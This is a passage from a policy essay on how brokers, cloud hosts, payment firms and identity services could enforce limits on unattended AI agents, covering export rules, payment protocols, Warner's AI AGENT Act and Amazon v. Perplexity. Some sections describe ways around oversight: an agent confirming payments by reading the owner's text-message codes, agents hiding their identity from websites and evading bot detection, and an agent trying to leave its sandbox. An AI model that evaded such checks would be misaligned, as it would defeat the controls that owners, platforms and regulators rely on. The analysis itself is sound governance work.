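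The regulators found that Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the entire order, and that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all its alerts. The parts of the order that Citigroup's software blocked never reached the market. The warning depended on someone reading it, and it failed for much the same reason that many testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command.

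Exchange inspections in India covering October 2025 to March 2026 found lapses among the brokers who control access to the market (Tiwari, 2026, *NSE flags broker lapses in margin trading, client funds and cybersecurity*). Some brokers had failed to monitor their clients' trading, and some had not enabled two-factor authentication on critical systems. Some of the brokers' local representatives had obtained clients' passwords and traded for them, which would make a record of who placed an order misleading. The exchange didn't publish how common each lapse was. The findings are a reason for caution about relying on brokers, but they don't show how well the new algorithm rules work, because those rules did not yet apply to every broker during that period.

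NSE lets "tech-savvy" investors run programs on their own systems, but vendors' programs must run on the broker's servers. Tiwari's *Street signs* reports that in November 2026 the exchange warned brokers and vendors against passing off ordinary investors as tech-savvy. Brokers must now obtain a signed undertaking from each client classed as tech-savvy, confirming that the client is eligible.

A broker that leaves out the undertaking may have to pay ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000 (a little over $1,000). The penalty reaches that limit at 20 clients, so a broker that left out the undertaking for 20,000 clients would pay no more. This is a very weak deterrent for a large broker unless the exchange also uses its other powers.

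The category is also becoming harder to apply. It is meant for investors who develop their own algorithms "using programming knowledge", but someone who has never programmed can now ask a coding model to write a trading program and run it the same evening. It isn't obvious whether that person developed the program, and a signed undertaking won't resolve that.

### Five conditions for controlling access

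Despite these failures, brokers and exchanges can stop a trading program without finding its author or reading its code. This seems to depend on five conditions:

| Condition | How share trading meets it | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| There are few gates | Orders reach an exchange through its member brokers | One careless broker can let in the customers that others refuse |
| Licensed gatekeepers run them | A regulator can inspect brokers, fine them or stop them taking new customers | Penalties may be too small, or a broker may be checking its own programs |
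| The gatekeeper can measure the conduct | Each order has a price, a size and a time | Nobody can read from an order whether a person was watching |
| The gatekeeper can stop it at once | Software can refuse an order before it trades | The limit may not be connected to anything, as at Knight |
| There is no useful market outside | Listed shares trade mainly on exchanges and other regulated markets | Some trading may move to assets or venues that the rule doesn't cover |

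India comes close to meeting the first condition. According to Mint, the three largest brokers had a combined 58.9% of active clients in February 2026, so a regulator can reach most investors through three companies. But the people regulators are most concerned about won't choose brokers at random. If 95% of customers use careful brokers and 5% use a careless one, those who want to avoid the checks will tend to be among the 5%.

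The third condition matters most for the wording of a ban. Securities regulators succeeded by choosing limits that a gatekeeper can measure, such as the value of an order or the number of orders in a second, though none of these shows whether the investor was at the screen. A gatekeeper could enforce a $200 limit on what an agent's key spends between midnight and 6 a.m., but it couldn't enforce a rule that somebody must be paying attention. Controlling access therefore works much better for capping what unattended agents can do than for banning them.

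To stop an order at once, the gatekeeper must also act before the harm happens. That is easier with a share order, which has to pass through the broker's system, than with a task an agent can finish on its owner's computer. A bank, a cloud company or a login system would have to meet these conditions for its own part of an agent's work.

The last condition may be the hardest to reproduce outside finance. A program that trades listed shares is almost worthless without access to a market, so its owner has to accept a broker's terms. An agent that loses its payment account can't order chargers, but it can still write fraudulent messages or search for stolen passwords, and its owner may not need a regulated firm's permission for either.

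## Rules for cloud and hosting providers

Every agent needs a computer, including those that don't trade shares and so don't need a broker. The shop's owner could run the agent continuously on a laptop in the back room or on a machine rented from a host. A host can switch off a rented machine in seconds, so a legislature might want to make hosts responsible for the agents on their machines. But a host's ability to find an agent depends on how much of it the owner has put on the host's machines.

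### A small server or eight accelerators

If the scaffold calls a model on a developer's servers, the owner needs only the smallest server a host sells. Running a large open-weight model instead takes several accelerators, the specialised chips (often sold as graphics cards) that do a model's arithmetic. The table compares the cost of renting each setup for 30 days, using assumed round prices rather than any host's actual prices.

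| What runs on the host | Machine | Assumed price | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold only | Small shared server | $5 a month | $5 |
| Scaffold and a model with 35 billion parameters | One 24 GB graphics card | $0.40 an hour | $288 |
| Scaffold and a model with 1.05 trillion parameters | Eight 80 GB data-centre cards | $3 an hour each | $17,280 |

Even if the gap between the first and last rows were a tenth as large, hosting the large model would still cost more than 300 times as much as hosting the scaffold.

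The small server does hardly any work and sends very little data. A token is about four characters of English, so a half-hourly check that sends 20,000 tokens uploads around 80 kilobytes. That is less than 4 megabytes a day, about the size of a phone photo. Online shops and customer-service chatbots also call remote services all day, and many ordinary programs run on a timer, so a host would have little reason to pick out the shop's agent.

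A host can notice eight data-centre cards much more easily, because it has to set aside expensive hardware for one customer and can measure how much power the cards draw. The single graphics card in the middle row stands out less, since people also rent those for animation or coursework.

But the shop's owner would rarely be the customer renting eight cards. Buying tokens for the busier version of the shop's agent would cost about $1,960 over 30 days at the higher of the prices assumed earlier. Renting the cards would be cheaper only for someone running at least nine such agents, or 37 at the lower prices. The customer is more likely to be a company that runs an open-weight model and sells access to many shops. The host can see that company but not the shops it serves.

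### Hosts as intermediaries

The idea of using hosts to govern AI comes largely from Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes a role for compute providers between governments and the companies that build AI. It concentrates on the most advanced models and examines, among other things, whether hosts could do three jobs:

- verify who their customers are;
- classify workloads, which means working out what kind of job a customer's machines are doing;
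- account for computing, which means measuring how much of it a customer has used.

These rules suit the training of a large model. Training takes an enormous amount of computing, which a host has to measure anyway for billing, and it can last for weeks, which gives the host time to ask questions.

Usage accounting, workload classification and identity checks are much less suited to policing unattended agents. An agent's order for forty chargers takes the same computing whether or not the owner reads it first, so usage accounting can't show whether anyone did. Classification might show that eight GPUs are running a language model, but not whether its replies go to a person at a keyboard or to software that acts on them. Identity checks remain, and they let an investigator find out whom to ask once something has gone wrong.

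### The American draft rule of 2024

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American hosts to run such checks on their foreign customers. The proposal followed a 2021 presidential order on foreign hackers who rented American servers. It also followed a 2023 order that added a duty to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

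Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) explains why the government had trouble tracing these hackers. They could quickly swap one rented server for another and erase their tracks, and many rented through foreign resellers, which generally didn't keep track of who their customers were. Both problems would come up with agents, since an owner can copy the few files that make up a scaffold and its memory to a new host in minutes.

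The draft was broad enough to cover a $5 server. According to Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance* (2024), it applied to free trials and to any service on which customers could run software they chose. For a corporate customer, the host would have had to identify anyone who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least 25% of it. Foreign resellers would have needed identity checks too. Although the rule was about foreigners, a host can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information.

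Hosts objected to identity checks. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good security practice would do more to prevent abuse, and supported programmes to deter abuse instead. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from i2Coalition, a trade body for hosts and related companies, noted that most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses. Size matters because a check costs about the same however much the customer spends. If it costs $2 and the host earns $1 a month from a small server, the check uses up two months' profit from that server. For the customer with eight cards, the same check adds about 0.01% to the first month's bill.

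The proposal seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) lists no event after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), which draws on a copy of the document from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 order that was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks rest on the 2021 order, which Trump had signed, so a later administration could probably revive them without starting over.

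### The 2026 rule on remote access

American policy on hosts has since focused on China. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but not from renting them in a third country. The Commerce Department had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

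A new rule narrowed that position on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to export advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the duty extends to whoever holds the hardware afterwards, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. Data centres already giving those companies more than the set amount must get a licence within 90 days.

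The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together everything that the covered companies receive at one data centre. The data centre could still rent eight H100s to each of 94 Chinese companies, enough for each to run a trillion-parameter model, and stay just under the threshold. That may be reasonable for a rule about large clusters, but a ban on agents with a similar threshold would miss nearly all agents.

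Parts of the rule would still be worth copying. If a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information to verify compliance, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve. A ban on agents could likewise forbid a host from renting eight cards to a company that won't say what it sells and to whom. The host wouldn't have to prove anything about the company's agents before refusing.

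The rule also extends beyond the immediate customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and data centres may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. A host would face the same problem with a company that sells model access to shops.

Such rules can require someone to find out what a customer's software does. Under one exemption, no licence is needed if a data centre provides computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. Whoever checks may have only the customer's description to go on.

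### Which services a law would cover

The department may not have had the power to make all of this rule. It had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clear authority over rented computing. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026), but the Senate had not by mid-November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). Congress may instead act through a different bill with provisions on remote access, which congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence package. That package had yet to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

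The two versions of the Remote Access Security Act differ on a point that matters for agents. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, sorts cloud services into the usual types:

| Type of service | What the shop's owner would rent | Senate version | House version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A bare machine, on which the owner installs everything | Covers | Covers |
| Platform | A managed service that runs a model the owner chooses | Misses | Appears to cover |
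| Software | A finished product, such as access to a model | Misses | Appears to cover |

Under the Senate's wording, someone could escape the controls by moving the same work from a bare machine to a managed platform. IAPS recommends extending the controls to platforms, including services for training or operating AI models. It is more cautious about including software, because the House's wording could let the government control access to American AI models themselves. It wants Congress to set limits on any such power.

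A ban on agents would need the wider scope even more, because an agent's owner who can't rent eight GPUs will buy tokens from a company that can. If the law covers only bare machines, it won't reach that company's customers.

### What a host can see

A host learns a good deal about its customers without reading anything they store:

| The host can observe | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
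|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment card | Who to ask after an incident | A stolen card, or a reseller renting for somebody else |
| Number and type of cards, and hours of use | Whether the customer could run a large model | Training, scientific work or video |
| Size and timing of traffic | A program that wakes every half-hour | Any other scheduled job |
| Addresses the server contacts | Calls to a model developer, then to a wholesaler | An ordinary shop website with a chatbot |
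| Complaints from other networks | Attacks or spam coming from the server | A break-in by a third party |

The addresses a server contacts are probably the host's best clue that it is running an agent that uses a remote model. A server that contacts a model developer, then a wholesaler, then the developer again may well be running an agent loop. But the traffic is normally encrypted, so the host can't tell an order from a price check. An owner who approves each order from a phone would also produce much the same pattern.

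To find out whether an agent acts without human approval, the host would have to look inside the server. The scaffold's settings might show whether approvals are on, and its log would list what the agent did. These files may also contain passwords, customers' addresses and the owner's correspondence. A law requiring hosts to inspect them would mean searching millions of ordinary websites to find a much smaller number of agents.

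Complaints are the most practical basis for hosts to act on, although they arrive only after the harm. An attack on a wholesaler, for example, reveals the address of the server it came from, and the host can look up who rents that server. The host doesn't need to know whether an agent or a person launched the attack.

### The privacy objection and two replies

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* opposes broad know-your-customer duties for AI. It argues that they make sense only if, among other things, a company can identify risky transactions precisely without collecting unneeded information, and other remedies have proved inadequate. Its example is a developer that has to ask a corporate customer how many accounts will do cyber work, and what kind. No clear line separates risky cyber work from routine cyber work, so Cato expects governments to regulate too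 broadly and some firms to give up security research to avoid scrutiny. It would try higher penalties and better-funded enforcement before identity checks.

The objection to identity checks is strong for small servers, because a host would have to collect documents from everyone with a website and still couldn't use them to identify which customers run agents. It is weaker for customers that rent eight data-centre GPUs, because there are far fewer of them, many are companies, and a supplier that extends them credit may already know who they are.

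One reply is that hosts could report metadata, such as the number of cards and the hours of use, without disclosing the contents. As a partial step towards this, Nvidia will require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to adopt software that can track the chips' locations for government audits, according to Eastland. Auditors can learn nothing about a customer's letters or accounts from a chip's location, but they also cannot tell from it whether an agent is unattended.

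The other reply is attestation, which would let a machine prove what software it runs without showing anyone the data. It would work roughly like this:

1. The machine calculates a fingerprint of the scaffold as it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. A key built into the hardware signs the fingerprint, so that the customer can't forge it.
3. The host compares the fingerprint with a list of scaffolds that an inspector has approved, and refuses to run the rest.

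Attestation could show that the line asking for approval is still in the scaffold, but not that a person gave the answer, because another program could supply the "yes". The list would need a new entry for every update, and the fingerprint would have to include the owner's approval settings. The biggest problem is that the nine-line loop isn't on any list. To keep it off small servers, hosts would have to refuse every program that nobody had approved, which would end general-purpose hosting. Attestation seems more realistic for a firm that wants to prove its own compliance than for catching someone who is hiding an agent.

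Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, go further and propose registering each agent, tying it to a legally responsible person, and checking its authority at the moment it acts. They argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their proposal would be a real improvement on a name and a payment card. However, it needs organisations to admit only registered agents, and a host can't enforce that if it can't recognise an unregistered one. They also describe an Nvidia platform that confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave. Such a system would have been useful to OpenAI in July, and a careful deployer could choose a host that has one, but a fraudster would choose a host that doesn't.

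### What hosts can do through their own terms

A host can refuse a customer without a statute. Its terms of service can forbid unattended agents, or they can forbid spam and break-ins, whether a person or an agent commits them. A rule against spam and break-ins is easier to enforce because complaints provide evidence of a breach. A ban on unattended agents would give the host a reason to close an account once it learned that the account was running one, but wouldn't help the host find such agents.

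The host knows more if it installs the scaffold for the customer. If it offers OpenClaw as a one-click server, for example, it has a list of everyone who chose that option, and it chooses the initial settings. The rule on safer defaults suggested earlier for scaffold authors would fit such a host better, since it is a business with paying customers and an address. Customers could still change the settings or install the software themselves on an ordinary server.

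Hosts may also hesitate to report a suspicious customer if they fear a lawsuit. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of its sponsors said it would give them "the legal clarity they need", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill targets adversaries who evade export controls, but a law on agents could protect hosts in the same way when they report an account in good faith.

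### Where a refused operator can go

If a host refuses an owner, the owner can run the scaffold at home, since OpenClaw and ZeroClaw both run on ordinary computers. Hosting is a convenience for these programs, mainly because a rented server keeps running when the owner closes their laptop. Owners can also run the 35-billion-parameter model at home, but few would buy the hardware for the trillion-parameter one.

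If the largest cloud companies checked every customer and a few small hosts didn't, the people with the most to hide would use the small hosts. An offshore host may be beyond the law's reach altogether.

Resellers of model access matter more, because they let someone use a large model without renting any accelerators. A reseller that buys access from several developers or hosts may be the only company that knows who the user is. A rule that binds the host but not the reseller would leave the user anonymous. The rule could instead require resellers to identify their large customers, and hosts could refuse to supply resellers that don't.

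Decentralised markets match people who have spare computing power with people who want it, and no single company owns the machines. They offer little advantage over a laptop for running a scaffold, but they could be useful for running a medium-sized model on one card. A model spread over machines in many strangers' homes would probably run slowly, because the machines must exchange data over ordinary internet connections for every token. A seller with a full eight-card machine would avoid that problem, but investigators could look for that host.

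### How hosts compare with brokers

| Condition that helped with trading | Small server with a scaffold | Accelerators with a large model |
|---|---|---|
| There are few gates | No, since many hosts sell them and a laptop will do | Partly, since fewer companies have the hardware |
| Licensed gatekeepers run them | Generally no | Generally no, though export rules bind some |
| The gatekeeper can measure the conduct | It sees an ordinary server | It can count cards and hours, but not approvals |
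| The gatekeeper can stop it at once | It can switch off the server, but can't refuse one order | It can switch off the machine, along with everyone who shares it |
| There is no useful market outside | No | Partly, since a smaller model or a foreign host may do |

Small servers meet almost none of the conditions, so requiring hosts to find the agent scaffolds on them would be expensive and catch few. Large-model hosting meets more of the conditions, but the host can't block a single bad order before it goes through, which is what made the broker effective. If the host switched off a model seller's eight GPUs because of one fraudulent customer, it would also cut off every shop that uses the same machine. The host would do better to make the seller close that customer's account.

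It therefore seems sensible to license or register companies that rent out accelerators in quantity, and to require both them and anyone who resells access to a model to identify their customers. Investigators would then have a name when an agent does damage, and a regulator would have a provider it could order to cut off a particular account. These rules wouldn't be enough on their own to enforce a ban on unattended agents.

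Rules for cloud and hosting providers matter more when model weights are open. If an agent uses a downloaded model too large for a home computer, the provider whose accelerators it runs on may be the only company left that can cut it off.

The host's power is probably temporary for any given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag closed models by four to six months, and that models that fit on a consumer graphics card lag them by up to about a year. The host would therefore have a hold on that ability for roughly six to eight months, perhaps longer for agents, between its arrival in open-weight models and its arrival in models that fit on a consumer card. After that, the owner can cancel the rental and run the agent on a computer in the shop.

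## Rules for payment and identity services

A shop owner who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't depend on a developer or a host. But to buy chargers, the agent still has to log in to a wholesaler's website and pay. A legislature could therefore require banks, payment services and login systems to check what agents do, much as brokers check orders before they reach an exchange.

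### One order for forty chargers

Suppose the agent buys forty chargers at $10 each with the shop's credit card. A card payment normally works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket on the wholesaler's website and submits the card details.
2. The wholesaler's bank sends a request for $400 through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard.
3. The network passes the request to the issuer, the bank that gave the shop its card. The issuer checks the credit limit, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment.
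4. If the issuer approves, the wholesaler ships the chargers and receives the money later.

A signal that an agent is buying could be added at the first step and sent to the issuer with the request. A requirement for human confirmation fits better at the third step. European banks already ask cardholders to confirm many online purchases, often through a phone app.

The owner might still confirm without thinking. The issuer usually knows the seller and the total but not what is in the basket, so the prompt would look the same for forty chargers as for a $400 games console. If the bank sends a code by text message or email, an agent that can read the owner's messages may be able to confirm the payment without the owner.

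A spending cap depends much less on the owner's attention. If the agent mistakenly orders 4,000 chargers for $40,000, a card issuer with a $1,000 limit per purchase can decline the order without knowing whether anyone was awake. A daily limit would also stop the agent from splitting the order into forty purchases of $1,000. To apply these limits to agents, the issuer only has to know which cards they use.

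### Payment schemes for declared agents

In 2025 several payment companies introduced ways for an agent to identify itself when it buys something. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, is the most relevant to a ban because it treats present and absent users differently. A user who is present signs the exact basket and price. If the user will be away, they sign instructions in advance, such as "up to forty chargers, at most $12 each, before Friday", and the agent may buy once those conditions are met. A separate record can show the card network and the issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

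A legislature could build on this by requiring issuers to decline purchases above $200 when the user is absent. The signed instructions would also be better evidence than a log on the owner's computer, because the owner couldn't secretly change a copy held by someone else.

Other schemes deal with different parts of the purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant check an agent's digital signature to distinguish it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a substitute card number that the network can recognise. Stripe, a payment company, worked with OpenAI on a payment credential that is valid for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Those limits, like a broker's, still apply if the owner edits the agent's code.

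None of these schemes can detect an agent that doesn't use them. An owner can give the agent an ordinary card number to type into the checkout, and the issuer then receives much the same request as if the owner had typed it. Honest owners may use the schemes anyway because a signed instruction helps settle disputes, but a fraudster would have little reason to.

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets an agent pay a website without a card. The website responds to the agent's request with a price, the agent's software sends a signed payment, and the site delivers the data or service. The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. The buyer doesn't need an account with the seller, and no issuing bank can decline the payment.

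Exchanges that turn dollars into stablecoins often still have to identify their customers, and a stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze tokens at a particular address. These companies could act against an agent that investigators had already found, but they could not easily tell whether a payment came from an unattended agent.

### Cutting off spammers and casinos

There is good evidence that payment pressure can work against sellers. In 2011 Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. The sellers used many websites and servers, which they could replace cheaply, but most sales went through a handful of banks. In a 2012 follow-up, Damon McCoy and colleagues studied what happened when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. Banks closed sellers' accounts, and replacing those accounts was much harder than replacing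 a website.

The shop's agent, however, buys rather than sells. Its owner can switch to another card after losing access to one, whereas a spammer without a merchant account can't take card payments from anyone. The spam studies therefore support action against a business that charges customers to run fraudulent agents, because that business has to collect payments. They offer much less support for trying to find unattended agents among millions of cardholders.

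American law has also targeted online casinos through their payments. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 forbids gambling businesses from knowingly accepting most payments for unlawful online bets and requires payment firms to have procedures to block those payments. Card networks assign each merchant a code for its type of business, so a card issuer can decline payments with the gambling code.

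This works only if the label is accurate. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of three large poker sites, alleging that they had disguised players' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls from fake shops. The code could also block lawful payments, as when some banks kept declining payments for legal bets after New Jersey legalised online gambling in 2013.

Labelling payments made by agents would be even harder. A casino's type of business stays the same all day, but the shop's owner might order chargers by hand in the afternoon and leave the ordering to the agent at night, and the wholesaler's business code would be the same for both orders.

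Agents that never pay, such as one searching for stolen passwords, escape this route altogether. They may, however, need an account somewhere.

### How an agent can show whom it acts for

If the owner gives the agent the shop's password, the wholesaler's website can't easily tell the agent from the owner. Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed identifiers for AI agents that, somewhat like number plates, can be linked to information about the agent and the people responsible for it. Tobin South and colleagues have proposed delegated credentials, which would let a user give an agent some of their permissions without handing over a password. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) draw on both ideas in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* and point out that delegated credentials could extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people use an account with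 one service to log in to another.

Combined with signed web requests, a delegated credential could work like this for the shop:

1. The owner logs in to an identity service and lets the agent search the catalogue and place orders of up to $200 until the end of the month.
2. The identity service issues a signed credential that records the owner, the agent and these limits.
3. The agent's software attaches the credential to each request and signs the request with a secret key.
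4. The wholesaler's website checks both signatures and refuses an order for $400.
5. If something goes wrong, the owner or the identity service cancels the credential, and the shop's password stays the same.

This is much safer than sharing the password, which would let the agent do anything the owner can do on the site. An inspector can also test the limits easily. But the signatures don't show whether anyone was watching when the agent placed an order. They don't settle legal responsibility either, as Blycha and colleagues warned about agent protocols in general. An employee might have created the credential without the owner's knowledge.

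People can use many websites without giving a name, and they could lose that freedom if their agents had to identify them. Pattison and colleagues suggest that on such sites an agent should be able to show that somebody has authorised it without revealing who. A health forum could then admit the agent without learning which patient had sent it. The forum could stop a misbehaving agent by refusing its credential, but an investigator might need the identity service's help to find the person who sent it.

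### Senator Warner's registry

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), the main American proposal for identifying agents, is meant to let more of them into the market. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. His office's summary of the June draft, *AI AGENT Act*, describes a market in which startups' agents can compete with those of the largest technology companies.

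According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would give users of covered platforms the right to delegate shopping, posting and account settings to an agent. The platforms would have to offer registered agents an interface on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, and couldn't favour their own agents. Companies that provide agents would register with the FTC, which could remove those that broke the rules. The companies' duties would include following users' instructions, protecting users' data and keeping records that auditors can check in real time.

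The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would identify or develop the technical standards for how a user grants and withdraws permission, and for how a platform verifies an agent's identity, registration and actions. A platform could cut off an agent in appropriate cases, but would have to report refusals to the FTC, which could review them.

Congress could add a spending cap to the conditions for registration. A provider whose agents exceeded the cap would risk losing access to the largest shopping sites, which might deter it more than a fine. The registry would also give the FTC a list of companies to inspect.

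But the bill is poorly suited to the shop's homemade agent. It is written for agents that users get from outside providers, and it covers only certain large platforms, so a small wholesaler would probably be exempt. It is also written for agents that connect through their own interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts on the platform as if it were the user.

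The bill also doesn't decide who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than expected, the loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and, like the Kill Switch Act, will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

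### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has spent more than a year trying to block the kind of agent that Warner's bill does not cover. In 2025 the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

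Browsers send websites a short description of themselves called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when its assistant was active, although Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's agents weren't welcome. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon blocked the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA, the federal hacking law, and a similar California law. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. The Indian Express reported in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that the August decision was the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

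The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does so without authorisation, and the court reasoned in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) that "whoever" means a person. It considered the assistant a tool and the customer the person using it. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers had never accessed Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

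This reasoning suits a ban that binds deployers, because it treats the user as the person who acts. But the court left open whether Perplexity might exercise enough control over the assistant in another case, and whether the company could be liable under other laws. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the result might differ if an agent contacted a website directly from its developer's servers.

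The ruling also leaves websites free to forbid agents in their terms of service, and a website can win a contract claim even when its hacking claim fails. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat scraping LinkedIn's public pages as unauthorised access under the CFAA. According to Ropes & Gray, a lower court then found that the scraper, hiQ, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

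A website's owner can also sue for trespass if automated traffic harms its computers. In 2000 eBay won an injunction against a company whose software produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But three years later, California's highest court rejected a trespass claim by Intel over mass emails that hadn't damaged or impaired its servers. Someone whose restocking agent places a few orders a day would probably be safe from such a claim.

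MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon in September. Amazon then relied more on contract law. On the evening of 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had breached the terms they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

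Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon evidently found another way to recognise it. Recognising an agent may be easier when it is a product that many people use in the same way than when it is one that a single shop built for itself.

On 1 December a federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

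Amazon is an awkward choice of gatekeeper because it also sells AI agents. It objects that Muse appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says it can't see them, and that agents may choose worse products or delivery options. Perplexity claims that Amazon's real concern is that agents don't look at advertisements. The Ninth Circuit found that the evidence of harm from Perplexity's assistant was weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. If a ban let Amazon decide which agents were unsafe, Amazon could use that power against competitors.

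### Refusing agents that don't declare themselves

Even a neutral gatekeeper would have trouble with undeclared agents. If the wholesaler checks the credentials of declared agents and treats everyone else as human, an owner can avoid the limits by leaving out the credential. A ban enforced through labels therefore works only if websites can recognise undeclared automation and refuse it.

Detecting bots has become harder for websites. They used to look for suspicious internet addresses, superhuman speed and technical traces of a browser running without a screen. Now, as Pattison and colleagues describe, an agent can use a person's own browser after that person has logged in, and can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that revealed older bots. As websites add defences, developers and users keep finding ways around them.

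A website could instead make every visitor prove that they are human. If it had a million human visits a day and its test wrongly rejected 1% of them, it would turn away 10,000 visits a day, and those visitors would have to try again or identify themselves another way. This might only annoy a regular customer with an account, but someone seeking advice about a violent partner, or a whistleblower contacting a newspaper, may have good reasons not to show identification.

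A credential could prove that its holder is a person without giving a name, but the holder could then lend it to an agent. A website could limit how often it accepts each credential, which would make running large numbers of agents more expensive but wouldn't stop one shop's agent. Stricter identity checks would make lending riskier but would remove the anonymity the credential was supposed to protect.

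Requiring credentials for agents is much less of a burden where people already have to identify themselves. A bank knows its customers, so requiring a separate credential for any agent that moves money would not exclude anonymous visitors. The same rule for newspapers or public forums would burden many more people and prevent less damage. A legislature could limit the requirement to services such as banking, payroll and the remote control of industrial equipment.

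Pattison and colleagues would go further in protecting agents' access. They argue that anyone who may use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent, because the agent only exercises a right the person already has. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. A website may have a reason to stop customers from sharing an account with friends, who might otherwise have paid, but an agent would never have been a customer itself.

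The comparison doesn't fully capture how agents behave. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can generate twenty times as much traffic as a human user. An agent can also keep acting for months, including while the person who sent it is asleep. Pattison and colleagues accept limits for reasons such as server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy, and they allow that some online spaces may be meant only for humans. But they want any restriction to pass three tests: it must actually serve its purpose, no milder restriction would work as well, and its costs must not exceed its benefits.

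These tests are meant for private platforms but are also useful for judging a ban. Refusing every unattended agent would probably fail the second test for the shop, because a $200 spending limit would deal with most of the risk from mistaken orders. Refusing agents that can run code on a hospital's network is easier to defend. The paper accepts evidence from safety tests as well as past incidents, so a regulator wouldn't have to wait for an agent to harm a patient.

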